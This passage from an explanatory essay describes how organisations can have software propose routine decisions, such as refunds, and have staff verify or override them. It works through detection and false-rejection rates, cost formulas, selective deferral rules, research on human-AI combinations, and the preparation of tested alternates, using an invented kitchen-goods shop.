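# Decisions that a machine proposes and a person verifies, with alternates prepared for the wrong ones

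## How the process works and where the idea came from

Many organisations make the same kind of decision thousands of times, such as whether to refund a purchase, take down a post, or call a skin lesion suspicious. One way to handle these decisions is to have a machine suggest one for each case (the proposal) and a person with authority over the outcome (the verifier) accept or replace it before it takes effect. This arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". In *Human in the loop*, Gerlach (2026) recommends it for high-consequence work such as medical diagnoses, legal judgments and financial approvals.

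If the process includes only approval, the verifier has to improvise whenever the machine is wrong. In a fuller version, someone writes and tests a small set of executable alternates in advance, so that the verifier has a replacement for a wrong proposal. Verifiers' corrections also change what the machine proposes later.

### A refund request from start to finish

This section and later ones use the example of an invented shop that sells kitchen goods online and receives about a thousand refund requests a month. For each request, its staff can refund the money, replace the item, refuse, or refer the case to a supervisor.

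A customer writes that a kettle she bought 38 days ago leaks. The input is her message, the order record and a photograph. The software finds that the shop's refund window closed after 30 days and proposes refusing a refund. The verifier on duty, a clerk, sees a crack in the kettle's base. The shop covers manufacturing faults for a year, so the proposal is wrong. This case is an exception, meaning one for which the system's usual proposal fails.

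If the clerk accepted the proposal, the software would send the refusal letter and close the case. Anything else she does is an override. Most often she will pick an alternate. The "replace" button, for example, triggers a stock reservation, a return label and a letter that a colleague drafted and tested months ago, so her choice takes effect at once. If the kettle is out of stock and the customer would settle for half her money and a spare base, no alternate fits, and the clerk enters a free override by typing in the arrangement by hand. If the same address has reported five cracked kettles this year, she refers the request to a supervisor with more authority and more time. The software can also propose referral, for instance when the order record is missing.

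The last step is to record the input as the clerk saw it, the proposal, her decision, her reason and, once the shop knows it, the outcome. The shop can use this record to write an exception rule, a stored condition that changes the proposal for similar cases in future. Here the rule might be "if the customer reports a fault within a year, propose replacement". Without it, the software will propose refusing the next customer with a cracked kettle, and the result will depend on whether the next clerk looks at the photograph.

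### Four outcomes and two rates

A proposal is right if it matches the decision that a careful supervisor with all the facts would make under the shop's policy, and wrong otherwise. The verifier accepts or rejects it. Suppose that in one month the software gets 900 of 1,000 requests right, and the clerks respond as follows.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal right** | Right decision goes out: 855 | False rejection: 45 |
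| **Proposal wrong** | Missed error: 30 | Caught error: 70 |

The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong proposals that the verifier rejects, here 70 / (70 + 30) = 0.70. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of right proposals that the verifier rejects, here 45 / (45 + 855) = 0.05. Although f is only 5 per cent, 45 of the 115 rejections, nearly two in five, fell on right proposals, because right proposals are so much more common than wrong ones. A manager cannot work out either rate from the log of overrides, because the 30 missed errors among the 885 acceptances look like all the others. To find them, someone has to check an audit sample, a random selection of accepted proposals.

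The table comes from signal detection theory, which engineers developed in the Second World War for radar and sonar. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) recounts how researchers then used it to model people picking out signals from noise. David Woods, an engineering researcher at Westinghouse, applied it to people who filter a machine's answers. *Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) describes a model in which two quantities govern how well these people do. Sensitivity is the person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the person wants before accepting or rejecting an answer.

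Telling the clerks to be stricter changes only their criterion. In the simplest form of the model, with two bell curves of equal width, if clerks start at d = 0.70 and f = 0.05 and become strict enough to raise d to 0.85, f rises to about 0.13. In the month above, they would catch 15 more errors and wrongly reject about 70 more good proposals. Putting the photograph next to the proposal might raise sensitivity instead, which would allow d to rise while f stays the same. A clerk who rejects one proposal in ten at random has d = f = 0.10 and does not distinguish wrong proposals from good ones.

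### Where the process sits among its neighbours

"Human in the loop" often describes arrangements that work quite differently. The usual way to tell them apart is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. The middle column below paraphrases the condensed version of the scale that later writers reproduce.

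| Level | What the machine does | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Clerk reads the request and decides alone |
| 2 | Lists every option | Screen shows all four decisions |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Screen shows "refund" and "replace" |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Screen suggests refusal; clerk does the rest |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Clerk accepts a proposal |
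| 6 | Acts after a set time unless the person vetoes | Refusal goes out in an hour unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Clerk gets a notice of each refusal |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | Clerk can look up past refusals |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if it decides to | Clerk hears only what the software selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No clerk |

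The process is at level 5 when the verifier accepts the machine's proposal, at level 3 when she rejects it and picks one of the prepared alternates, and close to level 1 when she makes a free override. From level 7 upwards, the machine carries out proposals that nobody has checked first, a practice called auto-pass.

Under a veto arrangement (level 6), the machine carries out its proposal unless the person objects, so it proceeds whether a clerk agrees or is away at lunch. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that a veto assumes a person is monitoring the machine while it works, yet the level 6 scheme has no stop function.

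Other systems let the person decide first and have the machine comment. The clerk enters "refund", and the software warns her that the window closed eight days ago. Woods cites early medical programs of this type, among them ATTENDING, which critiqued a physician's plan for managing a patient. No level on the scale fits these systems exactly. Level 1 is the closest, since the clerk decides unaided, but the machine does help afterwards. The shop saves little labour because she has to work out every case. However, she commits to a decision before seeing the machine's comment, which should reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

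In a third arrangement, people see only the cases that the machine refers to them. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls this "learning to abstain". Most cases pass automatically and a few go to a person, so one desk runs at two levels. The weakness is that a person never sees the errors in cases the machine rates as certain. The software would have rated the cracked kettle that way, because 38 days is more than 30, and no clerk would have seen the case. Designers of AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, face the same choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes an "approver" whom the agent consults only when it fails, reaches a high-risk step or needs permission. This approver sees far fewer cases than a verifier does. The paper leaves open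 how to prevent "meaningless approvals". The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the paper's five levels and calls for stricter governance as autonomy rises.

Punzi and colleagues call a person who checks the machine's predictions "human oversight". They define it as a rule that takes the case, the machine's prediction and any extra expertise the person has, and returns "accept" or "reject". Their running example is a dermatologist who agrees or disagrees that an image shows a melanoma. Rejecting the answer to a yes-or-no question leaves only one other answer, but a rejection at the refund desk still leaves three possible decisions, which is where prepared alternates are useful.

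The ten levels are useful for describing where a process sits on the scale, but not for judging how good it is. Sheridan and Verplank's title for the table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and the original, which ran to three pages, separated functions that the short version blurs: getting options, selecting one, approving it, starting it and reporting. Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher number always means more power for the machine. A machine that only lists options may still control the decision if it filters the list and the person has no other way to learn what is missing. Similarly, whoever writes the short list of alternates shapes the verifier's choices whenever she rejects a proposal, though the free override lets her choose something that isn't on the list.

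Shneiderman (2020) objects to using a single scale on which more automation has to mean less human control, and proposes a separate axis for each. Propose-and-verify aims for a great deal of both, since the software does most of the work and nothing leaves the shop without a clerk's consent. In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan answers the complaint that the levels give designers no guidance by noting that the original paper was never meant to provide any.

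### From dividing tasks to joint systems

The question of which tasks to give a machine is older than the scale. In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. The list, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, described people as better at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement, and machines as faster, stronger and better at deduction. The version in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) also rates people as good at correcting errors and machines as poor at it. This is still the usual reason for having the machine propose and the person verify.

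Sheridan and Verplank turned to partial automation because fully autonomous undersea robots were beyond the engineering of 1978. They looked for ways to get some of the benefit while a human supervisor stayed in charge, and they expected better computers to increase the need for good interaction between people and machines. Bainbridge (1983) went further in *Ironies of Automation*, arguing that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers have since repeated the engineers' mistake. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after "men are better at, machines are better at", in which policymakers worry about what an algorithm cannot do, add a human to make up for it, and overlook how the combination behaves as a system.

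Woods had made that idea central to design in 1985. He was writing about expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge, typically as if-then rules, and offered diagnoses or recommendations. Their builders judged them by whether the answers were usually correct. In the typical session Woods described, the user entered data, the program gave an answer, and the user accepted or overrode it. The user therefore had to gather data and filter out bad answers, and the design gave almost no help with the filtering.

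Woods saw several dangers in this. The user is responsible for the outcome but can only say yes or no, and may reject everything or, where a mistaken override would have serious consequences, never override the machine. Filtering the machine's solutions takes expertise, which a person who does nothing else may lose. Users could solve each case themselves and compare answers, but that duplicates the machine's work. The pair might also do worse than the machine alone. Woods therefore wanted designers to judge person and machine together, as one "joint cognitive system", and to build programs that warn, remind and point out side effects instead of handing over solutions.

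His case rests largely on the analysis of a hypothetical program, and he conceded that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's answers. Still, propose-and-verify keeps the architecture he attacked, so anyone who builds it should answer his objections. Alternates are part of the answer, because they let the verifier choose another option instead of only accepting or rejecting the proposal. Woods quotes a complaint about chip-design software that shows what happens without them. The program lays out nearly the whole circuit but leaves five wires unfinished. The engineer doesn't know why it placed anything where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

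Expert systems' rules also became hard to maintain as exceptions accumulated, and careful checking could not fix this. Suppose the shop starts with "refuse after 30 days", adds "replace faulty goods within a year", and later adds "never replace clearance items". A cracked clearance kettle on day 38 now matches all three rules, and the answer depends on which one the program applies first. Each new rule can break cases that earlier rules had fixed, so somebody has to recheck the old cases each time. New exceptions also keep appearing. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms "notoriously brittle" because they consider only the measurable variables that designers thought of beforehand. Ripple-down rules, which attach each correction to the rule that went wrong, grew out of this maintenance problem.

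The process therefore works only if the verifier notices the error, the alternate fits the case, and the correction lasts without undoing earlier ones. Doing one of these well does not make up for doing another badly. The shop's clerks catch 70 of the 100 wrong proposals in a month. If the replacement fits in 56 of those 70 cases, 44 customers still get the wrong decision, not counting anyone whose right decision a clerk overturned. If none of the corrections reaches the software, it will make roughly 100 wrong proposals again in a similar month, and the clerks will have to catch the same kinds of error again.

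## When a human check is worth having

The clerks failed to correct 44 of the machine's wrong decisions that month and overturned 45 right ones, so 89 of the 1,000 requests ended wrongly. Without the clerks, 100 would have. Their checking reduced the number of errors by 11, and whether that justifies their wages depends on what each error costs.

### The cost formula

Let *e* be the share of proposals that are wrong, and *q* the chance that the replacement is right when the verifier catches a wrong proposal. *L* is the loss from one wrong decision, and *c* is the cost of one check. As before, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Assume for now that rejecting a right proposal always produces a wrong decision.

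The verifier catches a share *d* of the wrong proposals and replaces a share *q* of those correctly. She therefore repairs *edq* of all cases, and *e*(1 − *dq*) stay wrong. Right proposals make up 1 − *e* of the cases, and she spoils a share *f* of them. The error rate after checking is the sum of what she leaves wrong and what she spoils:

*e*(1 − *dq*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Without a check the error rate is simply *e*. The check lowers it by *edq* − (1 − *e*)*f*, and it pays when the money this saves exceeds the cost of looking:

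*L*[*edq* − (1 − *e*)*f*] > *c*

In an invented example, a larger retailer handles 1,000 refund requests a day, and its software gets 8 per cent of them wrong. Its clerks have *d* = 70 per cent and *f* = 2 per cent, and their replacement decisions are right 80 per cent of the time. A wrong decision costs the retailer $40 and a check costs 50 cents.

| | Wrong decisions a day | Loss from them | Cost of checks | Total |
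|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | $3,200 | $0 | $3,200 |
| Check, *d* = 70% | 53.6 | $2,144 | $500 | $2,644 |
| Check, *d* = 40% | 72.8 | $2,912 | $500 | $3,412 |

The check saves $556 a day when clerks detect 70 per cent of the wrong proposals. When they detect 40 per cent, it still prevents about seven errors a day but loses the retailer $212 a day. It breaks even at a detection rate of about 48 per cent, so a manager who has never measured *d* cannot know whether the check saves money.

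Correct replacements matter as much as detection, because *d* and *q* enter the formula only as a product. If clerks still detect 70 per cent of wrong proposals but only half of their replacements are right, the daily total is $3,316, which is again worse than no check. Each increase of ten percentage points in *q* is worth $224 a day here.

The same reasoning gives the verifier a rule for a single case. If she thinks the proposal is wrong with probability *p*, rejecting it repairs an error with probability *pq* and creates one with probability 1 − *p*. She should reject only when *p* is above 1/(1 + *q*), which is 56 per cent when *q* is 80 per cent and 67 per cent when *q* is 50 per cent. A verifier with poor alternates should therefore accept some proposals that a verifier with good alternates should reject.

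Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. A false rejection does little harm if the clerk refers the case to a supervisor who restores the original decision, but the retailer still pays for the supervisor's time. If a missed error costs *M* and a false rejection costs a different amount, *F*, the condition becomes *edqM* − (1 − *e*)*fF* > *c*.

Separate losses matter most where errors are rare but very large. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes automatic pricing that put a $23 million price on a textbook, and a failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost small vendors up to £100,000. Almost any clerk would notice such a price, and would seldom mistake a normal price for one. If the clerk caught and corrected every such error and rejected no correct prices, a 50-cent check on each price would save money when more than one price in 200,000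 would otherwise cause a $100,000 loss. A limit in the software may prevent the same errors for less. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024), describes how Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, caps both the discounts its pricing algorithm may set and weekly price changes.

### What happens as the system improves

If the retailer buys better software and *e* falls from 8 to 2 per cent while the clerks work exactly as before, the check raises the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 28.4 a day. The clerks repair about 11 wrong proposals but spoil nearly 20 right ones, so the check does harm even if their labour is free.

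A free check breaks even when the software's error rate is *e* = *f*/(*dq* + *f*), which is about 3.4 per cent with these figures. Once the retailer counts the 50 cents, the software has to be wrong at least 5.6 per cent of the time for the check to be worth having. A check that was worthwhile at 8 per cent can therefore stop being so as the software improves, even if the clerks are as good as before, and the manager should redo the calculation after every upgrade.

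Cutting false rejections helps a good deal at this stage. If the clerks lowered *f* to 0.5 per cent and kept *d* at 70 per cent, a free check would be worth having as long as the software's error rate was above 0.9 per cent, and a 50-cent check as long as it was above 3.1 per cent. In practice, *d* and *f* tend to move together, as the signal detection model implies, so clerks who simply become more reluctant to reject will also miss more errors.

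To adapt as errors become rare, a verifier would have to know the current error rate, and a clerk who sees only her own overrides does not. If she did know it, she would sensibly want stronger evidence before rejecting a proposal. If she also judged probabilities accurately and followed the 56 per cent rule, her check would never make matters worse on average, though its value would shrink towards zero.

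Better machine proposals can also outperform people who improve the current ones. A research summary from Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales force vary list prices locally. Further analysis estimated that central prices tailored to each market, using only the information already behind the list prices, could have raised profit by up to 27 per cent over what local discretion earned. Although this estimate was not tested in a trial, it is a reason to compare a human check with better software as well as with the software already in place.

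The formula also leaves out what the system learns from overrides. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of work by Maxime Cohen and co-authors, notes that when a manager overrides a price, customers respond to the manager's price and the algorithm learns from their response. An override can therefore improve or worsen later decisions as well as the one it changes.

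### Sending only some cases to a person

The retailer can have clerks check only the difficult requests. Suppose its software is wrong in 30 per cent of 200 difficult requests and 2.5 per cent of the other 800, which again makes 80 errors. If clerks check only the 200, they leave 29.2 wrong decisions there, and the 20 errors among the other 800 go through, for a total of 49.2 wrong decisions and a cost of $2,068 a day. Checking all 1,000 would cost more and leave more errors, because the clerks would also wrongly change some of the 780 correct proposals among the other 800.

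The hard part is picking the 200. The oldest method, which Punzi and colleagues trace to Chow, uses the machine's own confidence. In the basic version, a right answer has no penalty, a wrong answer has a penalty of 1, and handing the case over has a fixed penalty *R*. If the machine's best answer is right with probability *p*, letting it through has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*. The machine should hand over the case when 1 − *p* is greater than *R*, which means when its confidence is below 1 − *R*.

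At the retailer, a check costs 50 cents and an error $40, so *R* would be 0.0125 and clerks would see every case with confidence below 98.75 per cent. That threshold assumes that a clerk always gets the case right. Applying the cost formula to a single case allows for her mistakes, and it gives a different threshold:

1 − *p* > (*c*/*L* + *f*)/(*dq* + *f*)

The right-hand side is 5.6 per cent, so clerks should see only cases where the machine's confidence is below 94.4 per cent. An organisation that cannot estimate what errors cost can start from its staffing instead. Punzi and colleagues describe a version that sets a minimum share of cases for the machine to decide, then minimises the errors among them.

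All of this depends on calibration. A calibrated machine is right in 97 per cent of the cases where it reports 97 per cent confidence. Suppose the retailer's software reports 97 per cent confidence on late requests for faulty goods but is right only 85 per cent of the time. The rule lets all these requests through unchecked, and each costs the retailer on average about $2.18 more than if a clerk had checked it. Underconfidence wastes money too. If the software reports 90 per cent confidence on cases where it is right 99 per cent of the time, the rule sends them to clerks, and the retailer loses on average about $1.07 per case.

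If overconfidence is uniform, the retailer can correct it by comparing reported confidence with audit results and moving the threshold. Overconfidence that affects only some kinds of case is harder to correct, and Punzi and colleagues mention separate local thresholds for it. They also distinguish ambiguous cases, which sit near the boundary between two answers, from novel ones, which differ from anything in the training data. A confidence score is suited to finding ambiguous cases, but finding novel ones often takes a separate detector that uses only the input.

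Chow's rule also charges the same amount for every handover, as if people were equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption. The system estimates the chance that the machine is right on this case, *m*, and the chance that the person would be right, *h*. In a simple form, it hands over the case when

*h* − *m* > *c*/*L*

At the retailer, a handover is justified only if the clerk's chance of being right exceeds the software's by more than 1.25 percentage points. In a tangled warranty dispute, the software might have an 80 per cent chance of being right and a clerk 75 per cent. Chow's rule sends the dispute to the clerk, who is more likely to be wrong, whereas learning to defer leaves it with the software. The adjusted threshold of 94.4 per cent, which assumes that clerks are equally good at everything, can also keep a case that should go to a clerk. If the software has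 a 96 per cent chance of being right about a photograph of damage and a clerk 99.5 per cent, the threshold lets the proposal through, although the gap of 3.5 points justifies a handover. Punzi and colleagues report a proof by Madras and colleagues that Chow's kind of rule is the special case of learning to defer in which every handover has the same fixed cost.

Learning to defer relies on estimates of the software's accuracy and the person's, and either can be wrong. If the software estimates its accuracy on clearance items at 98 per cent but is right only 85 per cent of the time, it will decide them itself instead of sending them to a clerk who would get 95 per cent right. The estimate of the person's accuracy comes from past human decisions. If earlier clerks had five minutes a case and today's have thirty seconds, the system will send people cases that they now get wrong. A new hire or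 a change of policy causes the same problem.

Under selective checking, the clerk also no longer sees a mixture of easy and hard requests, so values of *d* and *f* measured on the whole queue may not apply. Punzi and colleagues observe that a person may struggle with exactly the cases the machine found difficult, and that nobody had thoroughly studied how much rejection methods help when people work with them. In the example above, if detection on the 200 difficult cases fell from 70 to 50 per cent, selective checking would cost $2,452 a day. That is still cheaper than checking everything at the original detection rate, but it would leave 58.8 wrong decisions instead of 53.6.

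### Do people's corrections beat the proposals?

The formula allows for a person who makes the machine's results worse, and experiments show that this can happen. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (*g* = −0.27) when participants chose from a fixed set of options, as at a refund desk.

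Those systems are now old, and most of them were not generative. In the successor, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. Even with these better machines, combinations of people and machines again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the person or the machine alone (*g* = −0.35, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18).

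There are reasons to be cautious about this second result. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that had also measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers audited a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The tasks included creating content as well as making decisions, so the average doesn't measure propose-and-verify specifically. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so −0.35 is a poor forecast for any one workplace. But two largely separate bodies of research agree, which is hard to dismiss, and neither analysis deducts the checkers' wages.

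If the law requires a person to make the decision, a person working with a machine should be compared with a person working alone, and on average the combination does better. If the organisation could also let the machine act by itself, the combination has to beat whichever of the two is better alone, and on average it does not.

The average effect in the 2024 analysis combines opposite results. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI alone was better, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments from that analysis shows how this can happen even when the AI is equally accurate. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent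 and the combination 90 per cent. So *e* was 27 per cent in both tasks, but human involvement added four errors per hundred cases on the reviews and removed 17 on the birds.

Field experiments in business address the question more directly, because the participants know their trade and the researchers can measure financial results. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, worked with a retailer of car replacement parts whose merchants could override a data-driven decision tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall. They lowered it for mature and declining products but raised it for products in the growth stage.

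Five years later, a similar experiment found the opposite effect. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants at a spare parts chain change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used. Profitability was 4.92 per cent higher on average than with automation alone. The web appendix lists 24 merchants and 17,476 products. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so growth products alone are unlikely to account for the gain.

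One plausible reason for the reversal is that people intervened at a different point in the process. In the later experiment, a merchant who expected more demand could raise the forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much to stock. A clerk at the refund desk could likewise record "crack in base" and let the software work out the remedy. This idea is worth trying, but the experiments differed in other ways too, and neither tested this explanation against others.

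Zalando ran two experiments to test which price overrides to allow. Its algorithm sets discounts by product and country, and category managers can override them, though only to lower the price. Overrides made up about 7 per cent of daily prices. In the first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, Huelden and colleagues blocked the overrides that the company's software predicted would do badly for one group of products, and profit rose. In the second, on 650,000 products in eight countries, they blocked every override. Revenue fell and profit showed no significant change, because good and bad overrides roughly offset each other. Overrides that were predicted to do well had increased profit.

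Zalando in effect had the machine check the verifier. Such a filter can lower *f* without asking people to be more reluctant to override in general. But its score compares the expected margins of the two prices using the company's own predictions, so if a manager is right for a reason those predictions miss, the filter may block an override that the company needed. The first experiment suggests that this was not usually true of the worst-rated overrides, but a filter that blocked a larger share would be more likely to make this mistake.

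### Whether private information explains the difference

The usual explanation for these mixed results is that people help when they have information the system lacks. Growth-stage products fit this explanation, because new products have short sales records and a merchant may know why they are selling. Zalando's category managers fit it too, because they follow fashion trends that are hard to encode as data. But these managers also set the same discount in every country, ignoring differences that the algorithm can use, so a person with extra information may still make a worse decision overall.

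The most detailed test comes from demand forecasting, though the software dates from the early 2000s. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) studied three manufacturers and a retailer whose staff adjusted statistical forecasts to allow for promotions, weather and other news. They took the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the forecaster thought the news was. At the manufacturers, small upward adjustments were in the right direction 55 per cent of the time and large ones 74 per cent. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63 and 79 per cent.

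That supports the information explanation, although size is only a stand-in for reliability. Downward adjustments at the manufacturers cut the average percentage error from 46.9 to 26.6 per cent, whereas upward ones raised it from 29.1 to 39.6. Staff who expected a promotion to lift sales often had real information and got the direction right, but overestimated the effect. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, put the manufacturers' overall gain from adjusting at 3.6 percentage points and calculated that it would have exceeded 20 points if staff had made only the downward changes. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), the peer-reviewed account by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, confirms that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies and that small ones often reduced it.

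At the fourth company, the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32 to 65 per cent. Fildes and Goodwin then found that its forecasters, instead of predicting demand, were often estimating how much stock would cover all but extreme demand and calling that the forecast. Some of the overrides that made the forecasts less accurate may therefore have been sensible stocking decisions. Estimates of *e*, *d* and *f* can be misleading in the same way if the verifier and the auditor have different ideas of a right decision.

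Consistency can also be worth more than private knowledge. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices. In a field experiment, salespeople earned 11 per cent more profit on quotes for which they received their own model's price, even though the model had no data on what the customer had just told them. It reproduced their pricing policy without their day-to-day lapses. Further calculations suggested that the salespeople still did better on unusual or complex quotes, so the researchers proposed a second model to divide quotes between person and machine, which is a form of learning to defer.

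The bird experiment counts against the simple form of the information explanation. Participants saw the same picture as the software and had no private facts about it, but the two combined still did better than either alone. Their skill seems to have failed on different pictures from the software's. Private information is therefore not necessary for a useful check, and the upward forecasts show that it is not sufficient either. The verifier has to recognise when her knowledge or skill should outweigh the proposal, and judge how far to depart from it.

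An organisation can test this on its own overrides if verifiers write down the fact they relied on. It can then check whether overrides based on new information, such as "customer's photograph shows a crack", turn out better than those based on a reason like "seems harsh". Few organisations keep such a record. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69 per cent of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. Where the stakes are low, as with a discount on boots, the organisation can also follow Zalando in carrying out the machine's proposal in a random share of the overridden cases and comparing the results.

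## Writing the alternates before they are needed

Good alternates should raise *q*, the chance that a replacement decision is right, because a clerk who picks a remedy that a colleague has already worked out and tried will usually do better than one who has to invent a remedy while other customers wait. But alternates take time to prepare, and one that fails after the clerk selects it can be worse than none, because she believes she has dealt with the case.

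### From past corrections to tested alternates

Writing alternates starts with reading past corrections. Clerks at the small shop catch about 70 wrong proposals a month, so three months of overrides give their manager about 210 cases to read. She should add any errors found in the audit sample. She should read the free overrides most closely, since they show what clerks did when nothing on the list fit.

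Next she groups the cases by cause. Sorting them by remedy would put cracked kettles together with parcels that held the wrong saucepan, since both customers got a replacement. Sorting by symptom is no better, since an action may fail because the plan behind it was wrong, and then repeating the action achieves nothing. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 types of failure, drawn from 55 studies of AI agents built on language models, and records whether each type arises while the agent plans or while it acts. At the refund desk, the symptom might be that a customer should have had her money back, and the cause that the software counts the 30 days from the order instead of the delivery. Somebody can write a remedy for that cause.

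An alternate is worth writing for a cause that is frequent or costly, and the cost formula can be used as a rough test. Clerks at the larger retailer catch 56 wrong proposals a day. Suppose one cause accounts for 5 per cent of those, or 2.8 a day, and an alternate raises the share of right replacements from 50 to 90 per cent. That makes about 1.1 more right decisions a day, worth $45, or about $16,000 a year. On the same assumptions, an alternate for a cause that comes up twice a year would be worth $32 a year, less than it would cost to write. Reports of a heater catching fire may be just as rare, but if one mishandled report could lead to an injury and a $100,000 claim, the retailer should have an alternate ready.

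Each alternate needs a condition the verifier can check using the information in front of her. The small shop's list might look like this.

| Cause of failure | Sign the clerk can see | Alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Software ignores photographs | Crack in the picture, order less than a year old | Replace the item as faulty |
| Order falls under another policy | "Wedding list" on the order | Apply the wedding-list rules |
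| Software counts from the order date | Courier's record shows a late delivery | Correct the date and run the software again |
| Item may be dangerous | Customer mentions smoke, shock or fire | Start the product-safety procedure |
| Order record is missing | Blank purchase date | Hold the case and ask for the receipt |
| Possible fraud | Several claims from one address | Refer to a supervisor |

The middle column is the hardest to write because people who know the software tend to describe a failure by its component ("date field not parsed"), which a clerk cannot see. *Overview of the Emergency and Abnormal Situations Project* (Burian, Dismukes and Barshi, 2003) describes a similar weakness in pilots' emergency procedures, which generally focus on aircraft systems instead of the situation as a whole. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi) reviewed incident reports and found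 that complications often arose from the materials meant to help the crew. Incident reports over-represent trouble, so they cannot show how often checklists work well, but they do show that a prepared response can cause problems.

The manager then applies the alternate to the old cases in its group to check that it would have given the right decision. She also tries it on similar-looking cases from other groups, where a hurried clerk might use it by mistake. To check that the alternate runs, someone presses the button on a dummy order and follows the order until the label prints, the stock count changes and the letter arrives. This can reveal errors such as last year's returns address in the letter.

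An alternate that people seldom use needs to be tested more than once. *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* (2019), an article from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, says that Amazon "almost never" uses fallback strategies in programs spread over many machines. It warns that a rarely triggered fallback can hide a bug for years. By the time the fallback runs, the engineers who wrote it will probably have forgotten how it works, and it may make the original problem worse.

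This warning matters less for common alternates. Clerks press "replace" many times a month and will soon notice if the label fails to print, but the product-safety procedure may go unused for half a year. Pilots practise emergency procedures twice a year or less, according to Burian and colleagues. A talk for reliability engineers (USENIX, 2020) concludes that people can rely on a standard procedure only if they run it regularly. The shop could run the safety procedure every month on an invented report of a smoking toaster.

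Each alternate needs a named owner who repeats the tests when the policy, the stock system or a supplier changes, and withdraws the alternate when the reason for it no longer applies. Without an owner, the wedding-list button may still allow 90 days long after the shop has cut the period to 60.

### Choosing the kind of alternate

The right kind of alternate depends on where the decision went wrong. The software ignores photographs, so it missed the branch of the shop's refund policy that covers manufacturing faults. The clerk only has to move the case to that branch. This kind of alternate is usually the easiest to write, and it carries little risk because the shop has already approved the result.

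When the machine has applied the wrong set of rules to a case, an alternate that uses a different set is better than one that changes a single answer. For example, an order from a wedding list may have its own time limit, exclusions and form of refund, so changing one answer under the ordinary rules could leave the others wrong.

If the software worked from a wrong fact, the verifier should correct the fact and run it again. A clerk who corrects the delivery date doesn't have to work out whether the customer should get a refund or a replacement, and whoever handles the next request will find the right date in the record. The spare-parts merchants worked this way when they changed a demand forecast and left the stocking to an algorithm. The new proposal may also be wrong, however, so it needs its own check.

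Some cases need a different procedure because the software has answered the wrong question. If a customer complains that a toaster smoked, the shop should treat the complaint as a safety report first, because choosing between refund, replacement and refusal won't stop it from selling more of the same toasters.

The verifier uses a safe default when they cannot get a missing fact in time. The default should keep later options open and do little harm if it is wrong. Holding the request and asking for a receipt usually does both, but it would be a bad default for the toaster, because the customer might keep using it.

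Referral suits cases where the facts are available but the verifier lacks the authority, skill or time to decide. Clerks can easily overuse it, since nobody blames them for asking. If they keep referring cases with the same cause, the supervisor's usual answer should become an alternate that clerks can use themselves.

When several kinds of alternate would work, the best one usually corrects the earliest step that went wrong, because the later steps can then follow from it. The full list may also grow far too long for a clerk to take in on one screen.

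### Worklets, which replace one step with a stored process

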